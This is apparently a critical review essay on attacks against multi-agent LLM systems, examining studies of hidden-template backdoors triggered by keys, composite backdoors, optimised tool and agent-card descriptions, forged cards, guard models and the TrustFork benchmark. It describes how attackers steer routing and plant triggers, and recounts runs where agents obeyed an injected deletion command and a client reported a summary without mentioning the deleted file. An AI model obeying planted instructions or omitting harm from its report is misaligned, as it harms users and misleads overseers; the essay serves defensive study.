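Arif and colleagues write that the attacker controls $\rho$ but can't modify the router. These claims are hard to reconcile, because $\rho$ describes how the router responds to the key. The attacker can choose where a template goes, but doesn't have the same control over how someone else's router responds.

They reply that an attacker can change where a segment goes by changing its wording, without touching the router's code, because common routers depend on that wording. On this reading, routing bias does not represent direct control, and optimising $\rho$ represents searching for wording that has the desired effect.

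There is good evidence that such wording exists, at least for routers that choose between a cheap and an expensive model. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) redirected most queries by adding a short optimised string, although plain instructions to the router worked poorly. *RerouteGuard* (2026) reports average attack success above 80% against four routers. These routers judge a query's difficulty, which is a different task from choosing between an account agent and a hotel agent.

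The reply is a better defence of the concept than of the experiment. Arif and colleagues' optimiser changes the number $\rho$ directly, without searching for wording that would change it, and the simulated router then uses the new value. The result therefore shows how well the attack would work if the attacker had already found a key with that effect. Finding one could be difficult, because the same string must shift the router, activate the template and look harmless to anyone who reads the query.

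The attacker chooses the key, and the key and the router together determine the bias. If a developer's fixed table sends segments to agents regardless of their wording, the bias is zero and the attack in the example falls back to 18%. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their router is abstract and present their results as evidence for a class of vulnerability, not as a claim about any deployed router.

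### Why use a key at all

If an attacker's template is already in every prompt of the account agent, it could take effect on every request, but the client would probably notice. Even a client that can't read the template can send the agent test requests and inspect the replies. A template that activates only when a request contains a key would pass tests that don't include that key.

Zhang and colleagues took the published prompt of a writing assistant from OpenAI's store of customised chatbots and added an instruction to refuse any request containing a certain string. The chatbot refused 85% of those requests. The altered prompt scored 0.372 on a standard measure of summary quality, compared with 0.374 for the original, so a test of summary quality might reveal little about the added instruction.

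Reading the template is a much better check than testing the agent. Zhang and colleagues added a similar instruction to 198 real prompts from the store. GPT-4, judging each prompt as a whole, detected 85% of the altered prompts but also flagged a quarter of the clean ones. When checking sentence by sentence, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 detected every altered prompt. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 5.8% of clean prompts, which would mean about 174,000 false alarms in a store with three million chatbots. Zhang and colleagues consider that impractical. A client with a dozen remote agents could easily tolerate that error rate, but only if the agents' providers agreed to show it the templates.

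Arif and colleagues claim that the hidden template looks harmless when read alone, but readers can't check this because they withhold the text of their keys and templates to prevent misuse. A template written to react to a key must somehow describe the key and what to do about it, and a careful reviewer could notice that description. The attack is hard to detect mainly because the client never gets to read the template.

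A key also limits who can use the attack. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) treats the hidden rule and its trigger as separate objects that different people may supply months apart. He argues that separating them makes each look less suspicious and lets the trigger be an ordinary phrase. But it also means someone who had no part in planting the rule could discover the trigger and use it. He found no public record up to 5 August 2026 of an attack that completed his full scenario, which runs from a dormant rule to destruction across many agents.

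A hosted provider can pass vetting more simply by showing a clean template first and changing it later (a rug pull). A key is therefore most useful to an attacker who can alter a template only once, or whose client keeps testing agents after approving them.

### How a key could enter an honest user's request

An attacker who wants to use a trigger against other users needs those users to include it in their requests. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) complain in *MetaBackdoor* that backdoor research often leaves unclear who is supposed to supply the trigger. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) does distinguish between innocent users who set off a backdoor by accident and people who know the trigger and use it on purpose.

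The attacker could choose a phrase that people often type, or get them to type an unusual one, perhaps as a promotional code. A common phrase reaches more victims but is more likely to turn up during vetting. If one account request in 1,000 contains the key by chance, a client that tests the account agent with 200 typical requests has an 18% chance of including the key at least once. Once approved, an agent that handles 10,000 account requests a day would receive about ten with the key. These odds favour the attacker, especially since a tester who sees one strange reply may dismiss it as a model error.

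In one version of Zhang and colleagues' attack, the trigger for the hidden instruction was the topic of a sentence rather than a specific string, so the attacker didn't need to change the input. For the travel assistant, such a trigger might be any question about transferring points. The router would already send that question to the account agent, so the attacker would need neither a key nor a routing bias.

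Wen and colleagues trained models to misbehave once the input passed a certain number of tokens. In a classification test, 90 poisoned training examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%. A long conversation can cross such a threshold without the user typing anything unusual. Splitting the input would hinder this trigger in a star topology, because each remote agent receives only a short segment.

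### Ordinary and composite backdoors

An ordinary backdoor is stored in a model's weights and reacts to one trigger. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that in an agent, the trigger can also arrive through a tool, a retrieved document or another agent. Zhang and colleagues produce similar behaviour with a prompt, without any training.

Even a single-trigger backdoor needs two parts, a trigger and a backdoored model, since the trigger has no effect on a clean one. When a user talks to a single chatbot, every word goes straight to the model, so the trigger always arrives. Arif and colleagues' conjunctive attack adds uncertainty about whether the trigger will reach the hidden template. If it always did, the attack would be essentially the same as Zhang and colleagues' attack on one remote agent.

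Arif and colleagues add, as a further contrast, that a prompt with a single trigger often looks suspicious in itself, which is true of rare strings but not of all triggers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a detector of out-of-place words flagged 79% of sentences with a trigger word, but only 17% of those whose trigger was a type of sentence structure.

The most similar earlier attack is the composite backdoor in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which puts two or more keys in different parts of one prompt. If the prompt asks the model to classify a message, for example, one key might be an everyday adverb in the instruction and the other an adverb in the message. The backdoor should activate only if both keys are present, each in its proper part. This makes accidental activation much rarer than with a single key. If each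 word appeared by chance in one prompt in 1,000, independently of the other, both would appear in one in a million.

In Huang and colleagues' attack, the attacker supplies the model and controls all of its training, which is far more access than the conjunctive attack needs. The training has to teach the model both when to react and when not to. Positive examples pair all the keys with the attacker's chosen answer, while negative examples pair only some of the keys with the correct answer. With $n$ keys, there are $2^n - 2$ combinations that contain some but not all of the keys, or two when $n$ is 2.

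Those two kinds of negative example weren't enough, because the model still reacted when both keys appeared in the same part of the prompt, an arrangement absent from its training data. Huang and colleagues therefore added three more kinds, with the keys in the wrong places. In an emotion classification test on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, positive examples amounting to 3% of the original training set then gave a success rate of 100%, and incomplete or misplaced keys set off the backdoor in at most 2.06% of cases. With too few negative examples, false activations on another model reached 35%. Larger models needed more poisoned examples, at least 5% for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and 10% for the 30-billion-parameter version.

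Wen and colleagues had a similar problem when they combined a trigger word with a length threshold. Their training data included examples with neither trigger, with each trigger alone, and with both, the same pattern as Arif and colleagues' four test conditions. The model tended to rely on the word and neglect the length, so they added more examples close to the threshold. A hidden template can also react to an incomplete trigger, which is another reason to test the template alone.

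The two attacks also differ in who could detect them. Both of Huang and colleagues' keys arrive in a single prompt, so a filter that reads the whole prompt can check everything the model receives. In the conjunctive attack, the client has the key and the compromised agent's owner has the template. The two appear together only in the input to the remote agent's model, and the client never sees that input. The complete harmful instruction still exists in one place, whereas *Collaborative Shadows* (2025) divides the malicious code into pieces across several agents, so that it becomes active only after every required piece has run exactly once.

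## What the tests of hidden templates show

Arif and colleagues tested the conjunctive attack in a simulation with a pool of 20 agent roles and a router that follows their formula. An episode runs from the user's request to the agents' replies, and they ran 50 episodes for each configuration. When both parts of the attack were present, it counted as a success if the segment with the trigger key reached the compromised agent and that agent printed the reserved marker word.

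### Three small models

The main tests used Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, open models small enough to run on an old gaming graphics card. All three used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt always produces the same reply. Any difference in outcome between identical requests therefore came from the router's random draws.

Arif and colleagues compared an unoptimised attack with versions in which they optimised some or all of the attacker's choices. The table shows each model's mean success rate with both the key and the hidden template present, followed in brackets by the lowest and highest rates among the star, chain and DAG topologies.

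| Model | Unoptimised | Routing bias and key placement optimised | Template position optimised as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 23% (10–40%) | 43% (30–60%) | 60% (40–100%) |
| Mistral-7B | 30% (10–40%) | 73% (40–100%) | 60% (40–100%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 33% (20–40%) | 67% (60–80%) | 65% (30–100%) |

Full optimisation roughly doubled the mean success rate on Mistral and Llama and more than doubled it on Gemma. On each model, the fully optimised attack succeeded every time in at least one topology. The lowest rates rose less evenly. On Llama, the lowest rate rose only from 20% to 30%, a difference that could easily be chance with 50 episodes per figure.

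Arif and colleagues write that full optimisation gave the highest mean and the highest minimum on all three models, but their figures support this only for Gemma. On Mistral, the attack did better on average before they optimised the template's position, and on Llama, the minimum rate fell from 60% to 30% when they optimised it. This is less surprising because the optimiser never tests the positions on a model. In the appendix, each position's effectiveness is a number that the optimiser adjusts, so it can rank a position highest without any test showing that the position works better.

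The summary figures don't quite match the detailed ones either. If Gemma's lowest rate was 40%, its highest 100% and its mean 60%, the remaining topology must also have had a rate of 40%. But the detailed results include a rate of 80% for Gemma. The error doesn't change the main finding that success went up, but it is a reason not to rely on any single number.

The evidence that topology affects attack success is weaker than the discussion suggests. The main text says attacks sometimes succeeded more often in DAGs before optimisation because routing paths compound, while the appendix gives the same reason for lower success in chains and DAGs. Averaged over the three models, the unoptimised attack succeeded 27% of the time in the star and 30% in each of the other topologies. Results for individual models varied a good deal between topologies, but in no consistent direction. For example, Gemma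 was most vulnerable in the DAG, where Mistral was least vulnerable.

### How much of the rise comes from the router

Arif and colleagues also ran the attack on two larger models, the open Llama-4-Scout and the closed GPT-5-mini, at three fixed values of the routing bias. As the bias increased, the attack's success rate rose from 19% to 69% on Llama-4-Scout and from 22% to 73% on GPT-5-mini.

The routing formula alone can explain almost all of this. Suppose that an account segment without the key reaches the compromised agent 30% of the time. Suppose also that when a segment with the key arrives, the hidden template takes effect 69% of the time on Llama-4-Scout and 73% on GPT-5-mini. Multiplying the chance of arrival by the chance of activation gives the calculated rates below.

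| Routing bias | Chance of arrival | Llama-4-Scout, measured | Llama-4-Scout, calculated | GPT-5-mini, measured | GPT-5-mini, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 19% | 21% | 22% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 47% | 48% | 51% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 69% | 69% | 73% | 73% |

Three assumed numbers reproduce all six measurements to within two percentage points. We therefore learn very little about GPT-5-mini from the rise from 22% to 73%. The experimenters raised the probability that the segment would reach the compromised agent, so it arrived more often. At a bias of 0.8 it always arrives, because 0.3 plus 0.8 is more than 1 and the formula caps the probability at 1. On this reading, the tests show only that each model obeyed the hidden template about 70% of the time when the key was present.

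The gains on the small models probably have the same cause. In a separate test on those models, success in the star rose from 20% to 80% as the bias increased from 0 to 0.8. Full optimisation produced a smaller increase on average, so the optimised bias could explain most or all of the improvement in the first table.

That separate test also produced the correlation of 0.995 between estimated and measured success. The two should be equal by definition if they come from the same episodes, but their published summaries differ by up to five percentage points. Perhaps Arif and colleagues averaged over models before multiplying, or took the figures from different runs.

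### Whether the key makes a difference

The best evidence for the conjunctive effect comes from the trials with no routing bias. On GPT-5-mini, the marker appeared in 22% of episodes with both the key and the hidden template, and in 2% with the template alone. The figures for Llama-4-Scout were 19% and 2%. If 30% of account segments arrived in both conditions, the template on GPT-5-mini took effect in about 73% of arrivals with the key and 7% without it.

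Yang and colleagues say these controls isolate the effect of combining the two parts, but the controls don't show the effect of having several agents. To test that, Yang and colleagues recommend removing the interaction and checking whether the failure persists, changes in size or disappears. Here, a researcher would put the key and the hidden template into a single agent's prompt, with no router. By the calculation above, the attack on GPT-5-mini would then succeed about 73% of the time, more than three times as often as with an unbiased router. Routing would therefore give the user some protection, because the key often goes to an honest agent. The attacker benefits from the multi-agent system because the client can't read the template.

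The controls look worse on the small models. In the detailed results from Arif and colleagues, after full optimisation, the hidden template alone produced the marker in 40% of episodes on Gemma and 50% on Mistral, in at least one topology each. They nevertheless describe false activations, meaning appearances of the marker without both parts present, as near zero in all conditions. A client that sent ten ordinary account requests to an agent with either failure rate would almost certainly see the marker at least once, so the key would no longer help the agent pass vetting.

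A rate of 50% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. The routing bias does nothing when the key is absent, so for the template to take effect half the time, at least half of ordinary account segments would have to reach the compromised agent. But the small models' success rates were only 15% to 20% when both parts were present and there was no bias. These sets of trials may have used different settings.

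When only the key was present, no agent had a hidden template, so nothing in an agent's prompt should have told it to print the marker. Llama 3 8B still printed it in 20% of episodes in one topology. The larger models printed it in 3% to 5% of episodes, about as often as with the template alone or slightly more often. The wording of the key may itself suggest the marker, which would make the key partly an ordinary direct injection. The simulation or its logs may also be faulty. Arif and colleagues call these activations rare false positives but do not explain them.

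### What a printed marker measures

In the worked example, the compromised account agent returns an ordinary account summary, then the marker, then a note announcing "simulated privileged behavior". The agent doesn't open another customer's record or send any data to the attacker. The note stands in for whatever harm a real attacker would want to cause.

Code can check a reply for an exact marker word without a person or another model judging it, and the word's appearance shows that text in a hidden template can control an agent's output. But printing a harmless word is easy, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests has no reason to refuse it. The same model might refuse to email a stranger's account details. Even if it were willing, it would have to find the right record, call the right tool with valid arguments and send the result somewhere the attacker could read it. Attacks of that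 kind probably succeed less than 73% of the time.

The marker test may be about right for subtler attacks. For example, an attacker could use a hidden template to make a hotel agent list one hotel first. A model wouldn't normally refuse that instruction, and following it requires no extra tool. But the test can't distinguish such attacks from ones that a model would refuse or that need an extra tool. Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers state which property an attack is supposed to violate and check that the damage occurred before they report a system-level risk.

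Work on related attacks shows that this is practical. Fogel and colleagues tested altered chat templates and counted an attack as successful if the model answered a factual question wrongly or included a link chosen by the attacker in its output. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* reports that the researchers ran about 72,000 queries and repeated the key tests on four programs for running models. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, count a run of another multi-agent attack as successful only if an agent executes the malicious code.

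*ElasticBack* (2026) describes the attack most like this one. The attacker hides a conditional rule in a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. When a trigger phrase appears, the skill steals secrets, runs unauthorised code or alters results. The attacker doesn't have to write the query, because the phrase can enter it through the skill's example prompts or a tool's output. But the rule and the script are in one skill that the victim's agent loads directly, so the attack doesn't depend on a router.

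### Guard models

Arif and colleagues tested five guard models, which are separate classifiers that inspect prompts or outputs. PromptGuard-86M screens for injections and jailbreaks, and four versions of Llama Guard screen for harmful content. They ran the guards on either the user's query before routing or the generated reply. They scored each guard by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

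Most of the guards caught a fair number of the unoptimised attacks, and the larger versions of Llama Guard did best. All the guards did much worse against the fully optimised attacks. The best one, Llama-Guard-3-8B, scored substantially lower, and the smaller guards detected almost nothing.

It is hard to see why optimisation should have this effect. The optimiser changes only the two placements and the routing bias, not the wording of the key or the hidden template. A guard that reads the query sees nearly the same words as before, and neither it nor a guard that reads the reply sees the template. Successful optimised attacks should also make the marker more common in replies. Arif and colleagues attribute the drop to better placement, which they think removes patterns that a detector could recognise. They withhold the wording of their keys and templates, so outsiders can't check what the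 guards were reacting to in the unoptimised attack.

The scores also don't show how many ordinary requests each guard would block, because Arif and colleagues calculated F1 only on episodes in which both parts were present. It also isn't clear that Llama Guard should have raised an alarm. An account summary followed by an odd word contains no violence, crime or other content that Llama Guard is meant to catch. If the hidden template had made the agent print a stranger's account details, the reply would have contained more evidence for a guard to detect.

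### Tool permissions and minimal input

They also tried two restrictions on GPT-5-mini, both with a routing bias of 0.8. A tool allowlist, which rejects calls to any tool not on a fixed list, lowered the success rate from 73% to 62%. The other restriction, which gave each agent only the minimal content of its own segment, lowered the rate to 58%.

Arif and colleagues add that the attack still sometimes succeeded "under full-stack controls", but their table has no result for the two restrictions together. If each restriction reduced success by the same proportion with or without the other, the combined success rate would be about 49%. This figure is calculated from that assumption, and the real rate could be higher or lower.

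Neither restriction blocks the behavior that the test measures. An agent can print a marker without calling any tool, so an allowlist has nothing to reject. Minimal input keeps the key, which is part of the segment, and doesn't change the agent's own template. The reductions may come from small changes that the restrictions made to the prompt, or partly from chance. Even if each rate is based on 150 episodes (50 per topology), the data would be consistent with a true reduction from the allowlist of anywhere from 1 to 21 percentage points.

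Whether an allowlist would stop a real theft depends on which tools the theft needs. If the hidden template contained an instruction to email the data and the account agent wasn't allowed to send email, the theft would fail every time, even if the model obeyed. If the instruction was to look up another customer with the same tool the agent uses for the user's balance, the allowlist would permit the call. The 62% figure doesn't apply to either case.

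### What a replication would need

Arif and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They note that they studied one compromised agent and didn't cover colluding agents, templates that adapt or attacks that develop over long interactions. They tested few models, topologies and defences, and their system has simpler tools and shorter workflows than commercial ones. They also accept that a marker doesn't capture every kind of harm, and call for tests with production-style routers and measures based on what agents do.

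No one seems to have published a replication on newer, stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Their low rates of injection through outside content may not extend to hidden templates. That resistance comes partly from training a model to distrust text in web pages and tool results, whereas a hidden template sits among the developer's instructions, which the model has learned to follow. The existing results don't suggest that capability helps either, since GPT-5-mini at a high bias did slightly worse than the small models did on average after optimisation. Arif and colleagues have published their code but not the real keys and templates, so anyone repeating the work would have to write new ones, which alone could change the results.

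A test on a real router would start with several agents that could plausibly take the same segment. The researcher would use one set of requests to search for a key, then use a fresh set to measure how often account segments reach the compromised agent with and without it. The difference between those rates is the routing bias, which the researcher would now be measuring instead of setting in advance. The client should also be able to reword segments as a careful client would, since a paraphrase can remove the key.

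To measure harm, the researcher could give the account agent a database of invented customers, a lookup tool and a way to send messages. The attack would succeed if another customer's balance appeared in a reply or message that the attacker could read, and the researcher would confirm this from the tool logs. The researcher should also record whether the agent still answers the user properly and whether anyone could notice the attack. *HARP* (2026), a framework for measuring how harm spreads through multi-agent systems, reports impact, stealth and usefulness alongside the success rate, because the attack that succeeds most often may not do the most damage.

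The four test conditions would stay, with more episodes and an added single-agent comparison. Distinguishing a true rate of 62% from one of 73% with reasonable reliability takes about 280 episodes in each condition. The template-only condition needs the most episodes, because the attacker's chance of passing a vetting process depends on how rarely the template takes effect by itself. If it never does so in 50 ordinary requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 ordinary requests to the compromised agent with no activations.

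## How the choice of remote agent can be manipulated

Arif and colleagues set the routing bias by hand, so their tests don't show how an attacker would get a real client to pick a hostile agent. That depends on how the client chooses an agent and who writes the text it bases that choice on.

### How clients choose an agent

The simplest router is a keyword rule, such as one that sends any segment containing "points" or "balance" to the account agent. The provider of a rival agent can't change this routing by editing the agent's description, but whoever writes the request can trigger the rule by including a keyword. A classifier is a small model that the developer trains on past segments, each labelled with the right agent. Its choice also depends on the wording of the request, though less predictably. A provider could influence it only through the training data, for example if the developer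 retrains it on records of which agents finished their tasks.

A similarity router also uses text that providers write. An embedding model converts the segment and each agent's description into lists of numbers, and the router picks the agent whose list is closest to the segment's. Suppose an honest account agent scores 0.70 for similarity to a rewards segment and a rival agent scores 0.60. If the rival's provider pastes typical customer questions into the rival agent's description, that agent's score might rise to 0.80, and it would get the segment without offering a better service.

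Many newer systems let an LLM choose a remote agent by reading the agents' descriptions. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi, which can each give the client's model a list of agents with descriptions and let it choose which one to call. A2A clients can do the same with agent cards. According to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), the client puts a card's free text straight into its model's context without human review. The agent's provider can therefore write text aimed at the model.

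The attacker first has to get onto the client's list of remote agents, which may come from a registry, the developer's configuration or the cards on providers' own domains. Publishing a card on a new domain is easy, but a client that reads only the cards its developer has listed will never fetch it.

### Descriptions that win the choice

To a client's model, a remote agent can look exactly like a tool, so experiments on tool choice are relevant to the choice of agent. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two identical tools and edited the description of one. They added one sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. With several edits combined, the edited tool got more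 than 11 times as much use as the original.

Milder claims in a tool's description also increased its use. GPT-4.1 used a tool described as actively maintained about four times as often as an otherwise identical tool. Mentioning a famous company or person increased GPT-4.1's use of a tool by 9% to 44%, but had almost no effect on the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

The order in which tools were listed affected the model's choice nearly as much as the most effective single sentence in a tool's description. When both descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders. If a list is alphabetical, an attacker could get a tool placed near the top by giving it a name that starts with A.

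Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tried similar edits on agent cards. GPT-4o and a Gemini model chose an agent for each of 106 flight bookings from options that included a modified copy of the ticketing agent. The copy won 89.6% of bookings when the same description appeared three times on its card, but it lost almost every time when its name was padded to three times the length. A description with a positive tone beat a negative one about 98% of the time. When the two were similar in tone, the more positive one won 84% of the time, which is a more useful figure because no provider would publish a negative description of its own agent. Qiao and colleagues don't mention the order of the cards when describing their method, so position may explain part of these results.

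An attacker can also search for a good description automatically. In *Attractive Metadata Attack* (2025), Mo, Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker can publish a tool on an open marketplace but can't see the victim's instructions or the inside of its model. An LLM writes a batch of tool names, descriptions and parameter lists. The attacker then measures how often a simulated agent picks each candidate over ordinary tools, keeps the best ones and has the LLM write variations on them. The score for each candidate is

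$$V = p + \lambda\,(p - p_{\text{parent}}),$$

where $p$ is the share of test requests on which the agent picks the candidate, $p_{\text{parent}}$ is the same share for the version it came from, and $\lambda$ sets how much improvement counts. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a candidate that has risen from 0.30 to 0.60 scores 0.75. One that has stayed at 0.70 scores only 0.70, so the search prefers the candidate that is still improving.

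Mo and colleagues tested the results in ten simulated jobs, such as managing a portfolio. Each agent held a fictional user's personal details and was instructed not to disclose them. The malicious tool took those details as parameters. The table shows how often the agent called the tool. An informed attacker knows the agent's field and its other tools.

| Model | Informed attacker, optimised description | Informed attacker, description from a simple prompt | Uninformed attacker, optimised description |
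|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 96% | 84% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95% | 86% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 72% | 23% |

The range of 81% to 95% in the paper's abstract applies only to the informed attacker. Optimisation added 4 to 12 percentage points to what a simple prompt achieved, so most of the danger doesn't depend on optimisation. Once an agent called the tool, it nearly always handed over the details. It also finished the user's original task in at least 86% of the informed attacker's runs, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

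The two prompt-based defences did little against the informed attacker. One rewrote the user's request, but the attack isn't in the request. The other instructed the agent to reject suspicious tools, which lowered the attack's success rate by at most 7 points. This second defence worked better against the uninformed attacker, lowering the rate by 22 points on Gemma.

### What a larger share is worth

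Suppose 20 equally good account agents compete for the travel assistant's rewards segments, and the client sends out 10,000 of these segments a day. A hostile agent with a 5% share reads 500 of them. If a better description raises its share to 50%, it reads 5,000. In Arif and colleagues' formula, the larger share would reflect a higher account affinity, which needs no trigger key.

The gain is larger if the attacker needs two segments from the same request, such as the flight dates and the home address. If one provider receives 5% of each kind of segment and the client chooses a provider for each segment independently, that provider gets both in 0.25% of requests. With a 50% share of each, it gets both in 25% of requests, a hundredfold increase. The number of different victims grows more slowly. A user who sends 12 rewards requests a year has a 46% chance of reaching the hostile agent at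 least once if its share is 5%, and is almost certain to if its share is 50%.

One flattering sentence probably wouldn't be enough to give an agent a 50% share. If it made the client seven times as likely to pick this agent as any one of the other 19, the agent's share would be 7/26, or 27%. An elevenfold advantage would give it 37%, and it would need a nineteenfold advantage to reach 50%. The advantage would also disappear if every provider added the same sentence, which honest providers have a commercial reason to do.

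### Instructions and look-alikes in agent cards

A card can also contain instructions. In Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), instructions in a malicious remote agent's card can lead the client to send user data to the attacker. Cohen, in *One Agent to Rule Them All*, attributes the problem to clients that put an outside card's text among their own instructions.

Such an attack can work even if the client never picks the attacker's agent. *MindGuard* (2025) describes two versions for MCP tools. In the first, a poisoned description makes the model call a legitimate tool unrelated to the user's request. In the second, the model calls the right tool with the wrong arguments, such as a different recipient for a payment. Invariant Labs' fact-of-the-day tool used the second version. A router that always preferred the honest agent would therefore give no protection if its model still read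 the hostile agent's card.

Other attackers copy an agent that the client already trusts. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) warns of forged cards at misspelt versions of a real provider's domain, which could draw sensitive tasks to the attacker's server. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) test this kind of attack by asking the client to pick from one genuine card and ten slightly altered forgeries. The attack succeeds unless the client picks the genuine card. A client that picked at random would fail 91% of the time, so a high attack success rate would mainly mean that the client had no way to tell the cards apart.

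Few agent cards are on the public web so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people labelled 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein and included a claim that it "should be the top recommendation" for such tools. A human reader would take this for ordinary marketing, which it may be, but a model may treat it as guidance on which agent to choose.

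### How displayed identity decides who is in charge

Mao and colleagues recorded which agent the client gave work to, and also which one it trusted to check that work, whose advice it took and which one carried out the action. Their benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks built from 30 scenarios, such as a cache-cleaning script that deletes too much or a web page with a hidden command. In each task, the client can call four agents. One is compromised, with private instructions to ignore risks, pursue the attack or seek authority, and the other three work for the user. The client can't change any files itself, so every change goes through an agent it has authorised.

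The client sees a label for each agent, unless the task hides it. The label may show the agent's model, its tier (frontier or efficient) or whether it is from the client's model family. In some tasks the labels are false. Mao and colleagues ran eight client models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in combinations with the three programs, and collected 27,826 valid runs. Another LLM judged the runs. It agreed with human experts on whether a compromised agent kept control after contradiction in 92.7% of 96 sampled cases.

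| False label | What happened to the compromised agent | True labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Client obtained its answer | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family | Client gave it work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Family | Its answer determined the action | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model | Client gave it work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Tier | Client called it first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Tier | It took part in carrying out the action | 14.6% | 18.5% |

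The effect is large on which agents get heard and smaller on which agents end up acting. The first row probably covers a different set of tasks from the second, since a client is unlikely to give an agent work in 62% of tasks but hear from it in only 26%. Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels alone, but in their worked examples the models behind the labels also change. In two of the three examples, the compromised agent also has a different place in the list, and Faghih and colleagues showed how much position can matter. The labels probably have an effect, but its size is uncertain.

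In one run, a user asked GLM-5.2 to free disk space with an installed cache cleaner, which had been poisoned. The labels presented an agent from GLM's own family as an outsider and GPT-5.6-Luna as a member of that family. GLM-5.2 asked the supposed outsider to inspect the script without deleting anything, then let GPT-5.6-Luna do the deleting. It assigned a third agent to check, but only after the deletion, and the poisoned cleaner stayed on the machine.

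When another agent contradicted a compromised agent's advice, the client still took that advice or let the compromised agent act on it in 72.0% of runs, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and program, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which the compromised agent kept its authority after being contradicted. If these are the runs behind the 72.0% figure, the contradiction occurred in only roughly 1,050 runs, or under 4% of the total.

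In OpenCode, the two Kimi models stuck with contradicted agents most often, in 92% and 100% of cases, yet their runs ended with the least harm. Part of the explanation is that the harm score covers all runs, including the many in which no contradiction arose. Even when the client had to consult all four agents, contradicting evidence was absent in 48.8% of tasks.

Consulting more agents helped only partly. With all four consulted, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of the tasks where some agent recommended a dangerous action, but it decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when the client corrected course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when the correction came later. The client still preferred the risky answer in 24.0% of cases when the contradiction came from an agent in its own model family, and in 3.3% when it came from an agent in another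 family.

In the most troubling run, Minimax-M3 was the client, and its four agents had no labels and their identities were hidden. The user wanted a summary of Python advice from a web page, which also contained an instruction to delete a file. The first agent, assigned to do the work, read the page and deleted the file. The second, assigned to verify the result, fetched the page again, confirmed the title, the headings and all nine topics, and also carried out the deletion command. The client adopted both agents' answers and gave the user the summary without mentioning the missing file.

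Only one agent in that task had instructions to pursue the attack, so the page must have hijacked at least one of these two. Having a second agent check the first adds little protection when both read the same poisoned page and have the same power to act on it.

### Remedies at the point of choice

The most direct response to misleading labels is to hide them. In tests with Minimax-M3 as the client, Mao and colleagues removed model names, tiers and families from the agents' descriptions and replies. This improved 20 of 24 measurements across the three programs. But the score for harm at the end of a run (0 to 100) fell only in OpenClaw, from 16.7 to 14.4, and rose slightly in OpenCode and Pi. Certifying that the labels were genuine raised the harm score in all three, perhaps because the client then relied on the labels more.

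Hiding names also has drawbacks. It raised the average OpenCode task time from 153 to 270 seconds, although the increase was small in the other two programs. It also prevents the client from seeing which models are stronger and saving the expensive ones for difficult segments. Shuffling the list before each choice has smaller drawbacks. It doesn't improve any single choice, but it stops the same provider from benefiting from the first position every time.

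A client can also screen cards before its model reads them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a screener that checks a card's format, searches for warning signs such as invisible characters and suspicious links, and has a separate LLM with no tools judge the text. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the LLM stage caught 97.0% of 600 manipulations the researchers had planted in real cards, and flagged one of the 60 untouched originals. On the 310 cards from the web, it caught 25 of the 28 that people had labelled suspicious or malicious, and wrongly flagged 14 others. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the benign cards. Mistral Nemo, a small open model, caught only about a third of the planted manipulations.

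Screening takes 1 to 17 seconds per card, depending on the judge, which is practical if the client repeats it only when a card changes. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues didn't test whether the planted text would have changed any client's choice, so some of what the screener caught may have been harmless. Screening also can't detect a provider whose card sounds honest but whose agent does something other than what the card describes, which Li and colleagues call capability cloaking.

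In a curated registry, staff review each agent before listing it. They can reject a misspelt copy of a known domain, and can write the descriptions themselves so that no provider's text reaches the client's model. This work is needed for every new agent and every update, and it delays honest newcomers. An attacker who breaks into an approved provider inherits its approval.

Fixed assignments give the strongest protection against this manipulation. If the developer's table sends every rewards segment to one named agent, a rival can't win any of them through its description. However, the developer has to update the table by hand, and the client can't switch to a better or cheaper agent that appears later. Recognising a rewards segment also still takes a rule or a classifier, which the wording of a request can mislead. The choice of provider matters much more too. In the example with 20 account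 agents, a hostile provider started with 500 segments a day, but it would receive all 10,000 if the developer had put it in the table.

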